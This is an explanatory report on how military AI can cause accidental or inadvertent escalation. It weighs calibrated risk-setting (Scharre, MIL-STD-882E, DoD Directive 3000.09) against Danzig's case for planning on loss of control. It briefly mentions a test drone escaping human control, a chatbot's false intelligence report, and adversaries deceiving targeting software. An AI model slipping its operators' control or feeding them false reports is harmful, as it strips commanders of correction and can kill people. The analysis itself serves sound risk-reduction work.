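# Managing accidental escalation and unintended effects of military AI

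## What can go wrong, and what the dispute is about

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work analysts, gunners and staff officers used to do. It can fail, and even when it works it can have unintended results. Between armed rivals, one side may mistake the other's software failure for an attack and respond with force. Governments and scholars disagree about how to manage that danger. Some think an armed force can raise or lower the risk as it chooses. Others expect accidents whatever level of risk it chooses, and want policy to prepare for them.

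### Where armed forces use AI

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists military uses that run from intelligence analysis and targeting advice to command, autonomous manoeuvre and routine office work. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that US forces prepared in spring 2026 to board a Chinese ship whose cargo an analyst's chatbot had misidentified. Chatbot use extends well beyond analysts, with more than 1.3 million US defence personnel using the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*.

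Targeting advice comes from decision-support systems, software that informs or advises a person who then decides. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes part of that pace to AI-assisted systems. Autonomous weapons pick their own targets. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that no human had guided it, because its wreck held cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna.

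The public evidence on cyber operations is thinner. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 in several fields, including cyber. Such requests show what a military wants to buy, which may differ from what it uses. The strategy that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled in January 2026 includes command projects that would bring AI into battlefield management and decision-making, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

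### Accidents, unintended effects and escalation

Suppose a state keeps an armed, uncrewed patrol boat (the "patrol drone") in a strait where a rival's ships also sail. Its software steers the boat, classifies nearby vessels and can fire a gun. A software fault could set off the gun with no target and no order. The drone could also fire on a rival coast guard cutter because the software has classified the cutter as an attacker. Or the drone could work as intended, and a crisis could still follow because its commander ordered it into waters that the rival treats as closed.

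An accident is an event that nobody intended, caused by a malfunction, an error or an unforeseen interaction between systems. The unprompted shot is plainly an accident, and so is the shot at the cutter. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation monograph written for the US Air Force, classes an attack on a misidentified target with navigation errors and mechanical failures. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) mentions a similar event in a US Navy trial, when a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard had to rescue the tugboat's captain.

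"Unintended effect" is the wider term, covering any result of using a system that its user did not seek, even if the system worked as designed. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how a sound system can still do the wrong thing. A human crew can act on an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but a drone follows its programmed rules even when they no longer fit the situation, and no commander can foresee every situation when approving those rules. Without malfunctioning, a patrol drone could answer a warning shot as programmed on the morning when the two governments have agreed to talk. It could also lose its radio link by design and go on patrolling after a ceasefire because no one can recall it.

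Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope past a threshold that matters to one of the parties. Accidents and unintended effects do not always cause escalation, and the capsized tugboat did not. Accidental escalation occurs when a conflict grows because of an event that no one with authority ordered. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers attacked London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities through the winter.

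Inadvertent escalation happens when someone deliberately orders an act without recognising that it crosses a threshold that will widen the conflict, as when the patrol drone sails into the closed waters. The standard historical case is Korea in 1950. American leaders considered whether advancing into North Korea might bring China into the war, dismissed the possibility, and then fought the Chinese army for two more years. Historians long placed the Chinese threshold at the Yalu river, on the border, but more recent work on Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south. If scholars could misplace the threshold for decades, a commander in the middle of a war can hardly count on finding it. The political scientist Barry Posen applied the idea to nuclear weapons in the 1980s. He argued that NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines during a conventional war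 might lead Moscow to fear a disabling first strike and use its own nuclear weapons while it could. Johnson (2021) applies this idea to AI in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, uses these terms differently from the older strategic literature. It reserves "accident" for a malfunction and ties inadvertent escalation to inappropriate use of AI by leaders or operators. The same event can therefore be classified in two ways. Suppose a commander sends the patrol drone out in fog, where nobody has ever tested it, and it fires on the cutter. Under the workshop's definition this is inadvertent escalation, because an operator used the system badly. In the older literature it is accidental,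 because no one ordered the shot. The workshop's definition of inadvertent escalation fits the voyage into closed waters poorly, since the operator may have used the drone just as the manual prescribes, but the older definition was made for such cases.

The older usage is more practical because it separates cases that need different remedies. Better training and firmer limits on use would keep the drone out of the fog, but they would not help in the closed waters, where the commander lacked knowledge of the rival. In the rest of this report, inadvertent escalation means a deliberate act that crosses a threshold the actor did not recognise, and a careless deployment that leads to a shot nobody ordered counts as an accident.

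All these terms classify events by what the drone's owner intended, which the rival cannot see. A government whose cutter comes under fire must decide whether the other government meant the shot as a signal or a machine malfunctioned. CNAS's 2021 paper points out that human crews pose the same problem, since a captain may also act without orders. Autonomy makes the problem harder because the shot may not reflect anyone's intention.

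### Deliberate orders on false information

One kind of event fits neither class cleanly. Suppose the software falsely reports that rival boats have attacked the patrol drone, and the commander orders a strike on their base in response. The strike is not an accident, because he ordered it and the missiles hit their target. He also did not overlook a threshold, because he knew he was escalating and thought he was justified.

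*Dangerous Thresholds* says that escalation in response to a false report "resembles accidental escalation in some ways", but does not settle whether it is accidental. However, a footnote suggests adding the Gulf of Tonkin incident to the monograph's list of accidents. In August 1964, two American destroyers spent hours defending themselves against a nonexistent attack. The United States then bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities, and Congress authorised the use of force. *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022), a study of the war in Ukraine by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), classes a Russian attack based on erroneous intelligence as unintentional escalation, along with the accidental targeting of NATO assets. An essay on AI and nuclear crises in the online magazine War on the Rocks also counts false alarms as a source of accidental risk.

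How to classify this case matters less than how to prevent it. The commander needed someone to check the report before he acted on it. A more reliable missile or better knowledge of his rival's thresholds would not have helped. It seems best to treat the case as a separate, mixed type, in which the information is wrong but the act is deliberate. Such cases may be common, since AI in intelligence, targeting and command mostly works by giving people information.

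### Misuse, attack and the reach of deterrence

Someone could also cause the same shot at the cutter deliberately. A sailor at the control station might fire out of anger, against orders. That is misuse, which means knowingly using the system in a way the rules forbid. Or the rival's own hard-liners, or a third country, might feed the drone false information so that it fires. That is an attack, even though the drone belongs to the side that was deceived. Homeland Security News Wire lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways an adversary can distort what a military AI system observes. When a third party draws two others into a fight, strategists call it catalytic escalation.

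Somebody meant each event to happen, so neither is an accident. But the angry sailor can still cause accidental escalation, because escalation is accidental when nobody with authority ordered it. *Dangerous Thresholds* includes cases in which forces misunderstand or disregard what their leaders want. Its leading example from recent American operations is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2003, which hardened Iraqi resistance to the occupation.

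The separation matters because the usual military answer to danger is deterrence, which works by influencing intentions. It persuades an adversary that an act is not worthwhile, either by threatening punishment or by making success look unlikely. This requires someone to weigh the act beforehand, which doesn't happen with a software fault. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, calls deterrence "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

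Threats can sometimes deter a state from putting an armed drone in the strait at all. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, threats cannot deter inadvertent escalation itself but can sometimes deter the act that leads to it. However, deterrence also creates opportunities for accidents, because a state that wants to look ready keeps more armed systems on patrol, closer to its rival and with less time to decide. *Dangerous Thresholds* warns that measures to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents that cause escalation more likely, but that steps to reassure a rival may signal a reluctance to fight and so invite a deliberate challenge.

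Accidents can only be managed, and the monograph's advice for doing so is fairly ordinary: reliable design, clear rules on when to fire, competent operators, and orders that reach the front line intact. For inadvertent escalation, it recommends telling the adversary where one's own thresholds lie and studying where the adversary's are. It says such measures will reduce accidents but not eliminate them.

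### The dispute

The two sides disagree about how much these measures reduce accidents. One side favors calibration, which means adjusting the degree of autonomy, testing, supervision and limits on use so that the level of risk matches the stakes. The owner of the patrol drone might let it steer but not shoot, test it in fog, keep it twenty miles from disputed waters, and relax these limits if war comes. CNAS's 2021 paper leans this way when it suggests that existing institutions may be able to manage the safety of military AI with some adaptation, although it also warns that competition could lead armed forces to cut testing short.

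The other side argues that policy should plan for failure. It starts from what Danzig calls loss of control, in which a technology produces accidents, emergent effects or openings for sabotage that its owner cannot prevent. Researchers who study industrial and military disasters have had a similar dispute for longer. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a debate between normal accidents theory, which holds that accidents in complex and tightly coupled systems have causes embedded in the systems themselves, and research on high-reliability organisations, which holds that disciplined institutions can run dangerous technology with very few failures. Two further camps take neither side. One regards falling behind a rival as the greater danger and wants to move as fast as possible, while the other wants fixed prohibitions that no commander can relax.

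The first of four questions that divide them is whether anyone can estimate the risk. Calibration requires at least a rough measure of it, and Danzig denies that reliable estimates are available. If he is right, the drone's owner can still adjust the twenty-mile distance but cannot know whether it is cautious or reckless.

Human supervision can mean that a person must approve each action (a human in the loop) or that a person watches and can stop the system (a human on the loop). Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, has promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Danzig judged in 2018 that the benefit of keeping humans in the loop was small and declining. Both could be right, since a person can make the final decision but contribute little to it.

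One dispute is about how often accidents escalate. *Machine Failing* calls an accident at sea one of the likeliest triggers of a war between the United States and China. CNAS (2024) objects that inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. (Its "inadvertent" is closer to what this report calls "accidental".) The two claims are compatible, because an accident could be one of the likeliest triggers of such a war and still be unlikely to start one. But they have different implications for policy. An armed force can tolerate more accidents if governments nearly always stop them from escalating than if one in fifty starts a war.

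A state may be able to limit the harm once the drone has fired. It can prepare alone by designing systems whose failures do less damage and by rehearsing its response to them. Other measures need the rival's cooperation. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as notifications and hotlines, that make rivals' conduct easier to interpret. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for what Washington calls "SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's official term for AI in general. Lonergan notes that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. The drone's owner could use such a channel to say within minutes that the shot at the cutter was a fault, but a government that had ordered the shot would have every reason to say the same.

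## The case for setting risk by degrees

A hotline is useful after a patrol drone has fired. Setting risk by degrees starts earlier, when the drone's owner makes two separate decisions, each on its own scale: how much the drone may do without a person, and how much danger the patrol justifies.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a CNAS paper, divides autonomy into three kinds of control. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons operate where nobody can monitor them and intervene in time. A weapon may have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may be an example. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that people directed the drone towards a petrol station and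 that its software then selected the target, probably some propane tanks.

The other scale is how much risk a commander will accept for a given gain, which can change even if the machine does not. In peacetime, an armed patrol through the strait may achieve little beyond demonstrating a presence, so even a small chance of firing on a cutter is too much. If the rival is about to land troops, the same chance may be tolerable. A machine's place on the autonomy scale also does not show how dangerous it is. Scharre, for example, describes a household thermostat as fully autonomous when it runs while its owner is out.

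### Damage before someone intervenes

Scharre divides the risk of using an autonomous system into the probability that it stops doing what its operator intended and the damage it can then do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. That damage depends on the system's weapon, surroundings, rate of fire, ammunition and range, and on how long a person needs to notice the fault and act. Multiplying the probability by the damage gives the expected damage.

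Suppose that on one mission in 1,000 a software fault makes the patrol drone mistake ordinary ships for attackers. The drone carries 50 rounds and fires one every three seconds. Suppose also that when a person must approve each shot, the fault fools them once before they see the result and stop approving. The drone then fires 1 wrong shot. If a person only supervises and takes a minute to understand what is happening and stop the drone, it fires 20. If there is no radio link, nobody can stop it and it fires all 50. The fault is equally common in all three cases, but over 1,000 missions the owner should expect 1, 20 or 50 wrong shots.

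Suppose the commander will accept at most 5 wrong shots per 1,000 missions. Requiring approval for each shot would meet that limit. So would sending the drone out with no link and only five rounds, or keeping all 50 rounds and making the fault ten times rarer. In wartime the commander might accept 30, and then supervision would be enough.

However, the chance that the drone fires at least one wrong shot is 1 in 1,000 per mission in all three cases, which the averages do not show. If the first shot at the cutter is enough to start a crisis, having a person approve shots reduces the damage to the cutter but does not make the crisis less likely. A supporter of calibration could reply that a rival is more likely to accept one shot as a malfunction than fifty. That is plausible, but it depends on how governments react, which the arithmetic does not measure.

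The example also assumes that the person never catches the error in time, but people sometimes do. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a missile by camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. As the picture cleared, the crew saw what looked like a church steeple, and three seconds before impact the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

Scharre is especially worried about many weapons failing together. Identical drones run identical software, so the same fog could confuse twenty of them at once, and together they could fire 1,000 rounds in a morning. The long-run average per mission would not change, but the worst day would be twenty times worse. Human crews also make mistakes, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same one at once. An owner therefore has to limit how many drones are at sea at once, as well as what each may do.

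His main military example is the Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a US battery misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. Its operator approved the shot, which killed the aircraft's crew. The Army then kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April another battery picked up a false missile track, and its operator switched the battery to "ready" without realising, or remembering, that in its current mode it would fire by itself. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These were two of only eleven Patriot engagements in the campaign.

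Scharre argues that human control still prevented something worse, because operators could stop between engagements. A fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the first error each time a friendly aircraft passed. That seems right about the first error, because its cause could recur. But the standby order was also a human correction, and it did not save the second pilot.

### What an armed force can adjust

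The area searched, the flight time and the number of shots all affect the risk, even if the targeting software stays the same. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has already chosen. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area for any radar. If both made the same identification error, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target, though each can hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the error over a flight of 8 to 24 hours.

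The type of target also affects the risk. A weapon that attacks only radars or incoming missiles endangers civilians less than one that attacks people, and Scharre doubts that fully autonomous weapons that target people have much military use. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes a similar distinction by environment. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but rejects them for close ground combat, where a figure in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

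The owner of a drone at sea must also decide what it does if its radio link fails. Scharre describes three options. Under "fail-safe" rules, the drone attacks only targets people have already approved. Under "fail-dangerous" rules, it may also use limited force to defend itself, and under "fail-deadly" rules, it may attack new targets it finds. Fail-deadly rules may already be in use. Homeland Security News Wire cites a Ukrainian developer's account of ten drones that had no communications link and relied on onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers.

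Testing reduces the probability of failure. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. But the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Test results also apply only to the version of the software tested. Homeland Security News Wire notes that some systems keep learning after deployment, so an earlier certification may no longer apply. An owner who wanted to calibrate such a system would have to freeze its software or retest it after every update.

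### The American safety table

Review can also be adjusted to the risk, with more senior officials required to accept greater risks. The US Department of Defense issued *MIL-STD-882E*, its system safety standard, in 2012, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, lists an amended version from September 2023. To grade risk under the standard, engineers identify each hazard, judge how severe and how probable the resulting mishap would be, and read the risk level from a table.

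The standard has four severity categories, which cover injury, environmental harm and financial loss. A death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million is Catastrophic. Critical mishaps include permanent partial disability and losses of at least $1 million. Marginal ones include injuries that cost working days and losses of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is Negligible. The standard defines probability in words, such as "unlikely, but possible", and gives numerical ranges as an example.

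| Probability (example band) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

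A sixth level, Eliminated, covers hazards that engineers have removed altogether. The Remote band is much wider than the bands above it because the committee that chose the numbers had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten with each one.

Gill's (2012) conference talk *MIL-STD-882E* lists eight steps in the standard's process. Engineers must look for ways to reduce the risk and verify that those measures worked. Someone with the right authority must then accept the remaining risk before the system exposes people or equipment to it. Under US acquisition rules, the service's top acquisition official must accept a High risk, while a programme manager can accept a Medium or Low one.

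A fatal shot from the patrol drone is Catastrophic. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 per mission, it is Occasional, so the risk is High. If engineers make the fault fifty times rarer, it becomes Remote and the risk drops to Serious. But the standard's verbal definitions refer to the life of an item. Over 200 missions, the improved drone has about a 1 in 250 chance of suffering the fault, so the probability is Occasional and the risk is High again. The rating depends on whether engineers count by the mission or by the drone's lifetime, so they need to state which they used.

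The table also misses much of what concerns Scharre. One death and fifty deaths are both Catastrophic, so the drone gets the same rating whether a person approves each shot or nobody can intervene. A shot that starts a war goes in the same column as one that kills a single fisherman. The standard partly makes up for this with a separate table for software, which accounts for how much control the software has and whether anything can intervene if it fails. More control and worse possible mishaps call for more rigorous analysis and testing. The stated reason for treating software separately is that the probability of a software failure is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data.

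### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, takes a similar approach to weapons. Its guidelines are meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version, which helps explain the overlap with his framework.

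Under the directive, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". A weapon must stay within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions. Developers must test it under realistic conditions. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised ones, such as those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

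The patrol drone would therefore need senior approval if it chose targets without a link, but not if a person approved each one. The directive bans no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense, a US trade publication, reported when the 2023 version came out. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. Supporters of calibration would consider this flexibility a strength, but it also makes a weapon's safety depend on what reviewers consider "appropriate".

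The directive seems not to have changed in 2025, since a June 2026 copy of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered a revision within 90 days and a review every year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The revision was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October. Congress may add its own requirements, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) indicates.

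It is hard to predict whether the revision will tighten or loosen the rules. The White House memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is what limits damage in Scharre's framework. But it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced models available without delay.

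The directive also covers only weapons, so it would not have applied to the chatbot whose false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security favors keeping the existing framework and tightening its definitions, because people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Either change could affect which systems go through senior review.

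### Why its supporters prefer calibration

The most basic argument for setting risk by degrees is that every available option carries some risk. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in eastern Afghanistan, Ramos authorised his men to engage what he believed was an approaching enemy. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported that belief, but it was wrong, and the shooting wounded two Rangers. No rule about autonomous weapons would have prevented this, because people made every decision.

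Doing without AI can also cause accidents. Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close combat, but he thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. Scharre sees a similar benefit in C-RAM, which protects US bases from rockets and mortars. Its software creates no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms each target. He thinks the software tracks friendly aircraft more reliably than human operators could. By 2016, at least 30 countries also had defensive systems with a supervised automatic mode, because a large missile attack could come too fast for people to approve each shot.

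This argument is much stronger for some weapons than for others. The supervised defences that Scharre describes fire at objects rather than people, and their operators are close enough to switch them off by hand. He finds the case for offensive weapons with no human link much less clear, and says the military need would have to be very high to justify the risk. A supporter of calibration can accept this, because the approach is meant to judge each use separately.

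They also argue that armed forces already decide this way. The USAF Airworthiness Office's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* applies the Pentagon's safety standard to programmes that design, buy, lease or modify aircraft. More dangerous weapons generally need more safeguards and more senior approval. Scharre adds that a state fighting for survival may reasonably accept operational risks that a safer state would refuse. If so, two rivals could both weigh the risks carefully and still accept very different levels of risk.

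The best evidence that discipline can reduce accidents comes from the US Navy's submarines. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing USS Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Scharre doubts that armed forces could apply such standards to autonomous weapons across many services and countries. The US submarine force is a small, specialised community, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Adversaries will also look for ways to deceive a weapon's software, whereas no enemy was trying to make SUBSAFE's checks fail.

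### What has to be true

Calibration requires failure rates that someone can estimate and supervision that works. Errors in the estimated failure rate matter less when comparing settings. If the patrol drone's fault occurs on one mission in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the expected numbers of wrong shots become 10, 200 and 500, but approving each shot remains the safest setting and cutting the link the most dangerous. Even an owner with no idea of the rate can know that fewer rounds and a smaller patrol area reduce the damage from a fault.

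The commander needs to know the error rate, since a limit of 5 wrong shots is little use to someone who cannot tell whether to expect 1 or 10. Scharre advises scepticism about any such estimate and expects complex weapons to eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. His framework is the best tool supporters of calibration have, but he is less confident in the approach than some of them are.

An error about supervision is more serious because it can make the settings equally risky. If the supervisor trusts the machine too much to intervene, the 20 wrong shots become 50. If the person approving each shot accepts whatever the software proposes, the single wrong shot also becomes 50. The owner would then believe one setting was fifty times safer than another when both carried the same risk.

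## The case for expecting loss of control and planning for it

Danzig thinks armed forces cannot count on reliable failure rates or effective supervision. In *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), he argues that the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates and should prepare for this.

### Why accidents are likely

Danzig describes new military technologies as complex, opaque, novel and interactive, and the patrol drone is all four. Its software has too many parts for engineers to test every combination, and they may be unable to explain why it mistook a cutter for an attacker. It has no long service record, and it operates among foreign ships and drones whose software its owner has never seen. Danzig expects such technologies to lead to accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, which come from several parts acting together rather than from any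 one alone. For example, if two rival drones each respond to an approaching vessel by moving closer, they could end up in a standoff that neither designer intended.

Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, an article based on a 2018 interview with Danzig, gives examples of error. A US nuclear test at Bikini Atoll exceeded its expected yield and exposed more than 600 people to fallout. Object-recognition software has confused a baseball bat with a toothbrush, and in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally after the system failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the bright sky. Danzig considers military systems harder to test than civilian ones because no exercise fully reproduces what an enemy will do, whereas driverless cars can be tested on public roads.

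His example of a whole system getting out of control is the start of the First World War. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation allowed the great powers to deploy huge armies quickly, which put pressure on each to move first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals refused because changing the plan would have thrown the army into chaos. Breaking Defense describes a similar pressure in cyber operations, since a rival can make a cyberweapon useless by patching the flaw it exploits. However, 1914 is weak evidence about accidents because governments ordered the mobilisations, which makes the case closer to inadvertent escalation.

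### Why superiority is not security

Danzig accepts that the United States should seek technological superiority, and deterring enemies is a strong reason to do so. But deterrence does not prevent accidents, and he thinks superiority makes them more likely. Other states almost always acquire a new military technology soon after its inventor does, and their safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded. The poorer safety record of Soviet and Russian submarines gives this some support. An accident abroad can also do damage in the United States, for instance if another country accidentally releases a pathogen or a computer virus.

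The spread of a technology also multiplies the interactions that could go wrong. If two navies run armed drones in the same strait, only one pair of fleets can misread each other. With five navies there are ten pairs, and with ten there are 45. The strait could therefore become more dangerous even if every navy made its own drones somewhat safer.

Danzig therefore expects progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control. Scharre made a related argument in Foreign Affairs (2019), that the belief in an AI race was more dangerous than falling behind because it would lead every country to rush unsafe systems into use. Supporters of calibration rely on Scharre's framework, so the two sides agree more here than their policies suggest.

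### People who depend on the machine

Danzig has a low opinion of keeping humans in the loop because they depend on machines for their information. Most commanders see a battle through radar, satellites and software that combines the data. In one of Breaking Defense's scenarios, an AI system blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid, so the person deciding whether to retaliate is considering the wrong country.

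Danzig applied the same reasoning to nuclear war in an interview with ChinaTalk recorded in July 2025, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A president told that missiles are on their way has perhaps 30 minutes to respond, and relies on satellites and models he probably does not understand. Danzig concedes that a president's sense of whether an attack is plausible may still matter. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly warns that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security.

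People can also fail when they suddenly have to take over from a machine. On Air France flight 447, a minor sensor fault caused the autopilot to switch off, and a junior pilot pulled up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. Breaking Defense attributes the crash to both the design and the pilot's training, and predicts the same combination of problems in armed forces, where operators are often new or change jobs too quickly to become experts.

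### What Danzig recommends

*Technology Roulette* makes five recommendations, which CNAS describes as ways to limit the likely increase in accidents and the harm they do. In the executive summary, Danzig wants the armed forces to shift some of their effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. For the patrol drone, this could mean that officers practise for the hour after a mistaken shot as seriously as they practise for a raid.

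He also wants designers to plan for failure from the start. He points to the insecurity of digital networks as evidence that regaining control of a technology is expensive, and perhaps impossible, once a country depends on it. In the interview he suggested built-in off switches, like the one that made the Stuxnet computer worm shut down after a set time. He also called for using red teams more. These are groups of outsiders who look for weaknesses in a system or plan.

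Danzig thinks the hardest task is working with opponents to help them control their own technology. CNAS's summary of the report mentions agreed reporting systems, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. His model is nuclear arms control, which was slow and imperfect but which he thinks made the world safer. In the 1960s many experts expected dozens of nuclear powers, but by 2018 there were nine. But he considers nuclear weapons the easier case, because they cannot copy themselves or change the code that controls them.

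A supporter of calibration could cite the nuclear record too. Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative paper, that in 70 years no warhead had detonated by accident, and nobody had launched one without authorisation or through miscalculation. This record may show that strict controls work, but there were close calls, and 70 years is too short to rule out a serious risk. If the chance of such an event had been 1 percent a year, there would still have been about an even chance of going 70 years without one. Rowan adds that American risk assessments may give too little weight to human error.

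### Whether the risk can be estimated

Even when accidents are certain to happen, it may be possible to estimate their frequency. Tyre makers know roughly how many of their tyres will burst because they have sold millions of similar tyres to people who drive on similar roads. The owner of an armed drone has no such record. The drone's software changes, and so does the behaviour of its rivals, some of whom may be trying to deceive it. Danzig's claim therefore has to rest on novelty, opacity and interaction, and it will be stronger for some weapons than for others. The accident rate of an air defence system that has been in service for decades should be easier to estimate than that of a new kind of armed drone.

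Others have expected failures without giving up on measuring the risks. Three months after Danzig's report, the American research organisation CNA (2018) published one that identified sources of operational risk in military AI and ways to mitigate them. It also described opportunities to use AI to make war less dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that AI will make military mistakes more likely and that several models working together could cause cascading failures. It proposes that AI researchers and arms control specialists collaborate to identify, measure and reduce the risks.

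Danzig's own argument includes qualitative estimates of the risk. He says that it will probably grow, that human supervision does little to reduce it, and that more attention could slow its growth. These claims require some knowledge of the risk. He seems to deny only that anyone can reliably quantify it.

Danzig also sees no apparent way to eliminate the risks or even to keep them from increasing. This appears to conflict with *Machine Failing*, which finds that decisions about software by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the danger in every accident it examines. Those people could have decided differently. Both claims can be true if Danzig means the total risk, which can rise with use even as each mission becomes safer. Suppose better procurement halves the rate at which patrol drones misfire, from one in 1,000 missions to one in 2,000, while the number of missions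 grows from 1,000 a year to 3,000. The navy should then expect 1.5 misfires a year instead of 1.

But the navy also decided how many missions to run, so it could stop the risk from growing. Danzig's claim is more convincing about other countries' fleets, which the navy does not control.

### How much calibration preparation needs

Preparing for accidents takes money and training time, so an armed force must decide which accidents to prepare for. A navy might rehearse for a mistaken shot, a drone that loses its link just before a ceasefire, or a false report of an attack. To choose sensibly, it needs some idea of which events are more likely and which would do more harm.

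Danzig's report reproduces a checklist that reflects the same need. According to Breaking Defense, Jason Matheny used it when he directed IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Before starting a programme, staff had to estimate how long a rival state or a well-funded terrorist group would take to turn the technology into a weapon. They also had to consider how foreign intelligence might misinterpret the programme and whether the United States would regret a leak of the technology. An official who drops a programme on these grounds is adjusting risk to the stakes, much as a supporter of calibration would.

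Danzig's side can reply that preparation requires a far less precise estimate of the risk. Suppose a mistaken shot would cost $200 million in damage, compensation and extra deployments, and that drills costing $1 million a year would halve that cost. The drills are worth the money if the chance of a mistaken shot is above 1 in 100 a year. One official may put the chance at 1 in 50 and another at 1 in 5, but both should vote for the drills.

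By contrast, a tenfold error in the failure rate can decide whether a setting, such as approval for each shot, meets the commander's limit.

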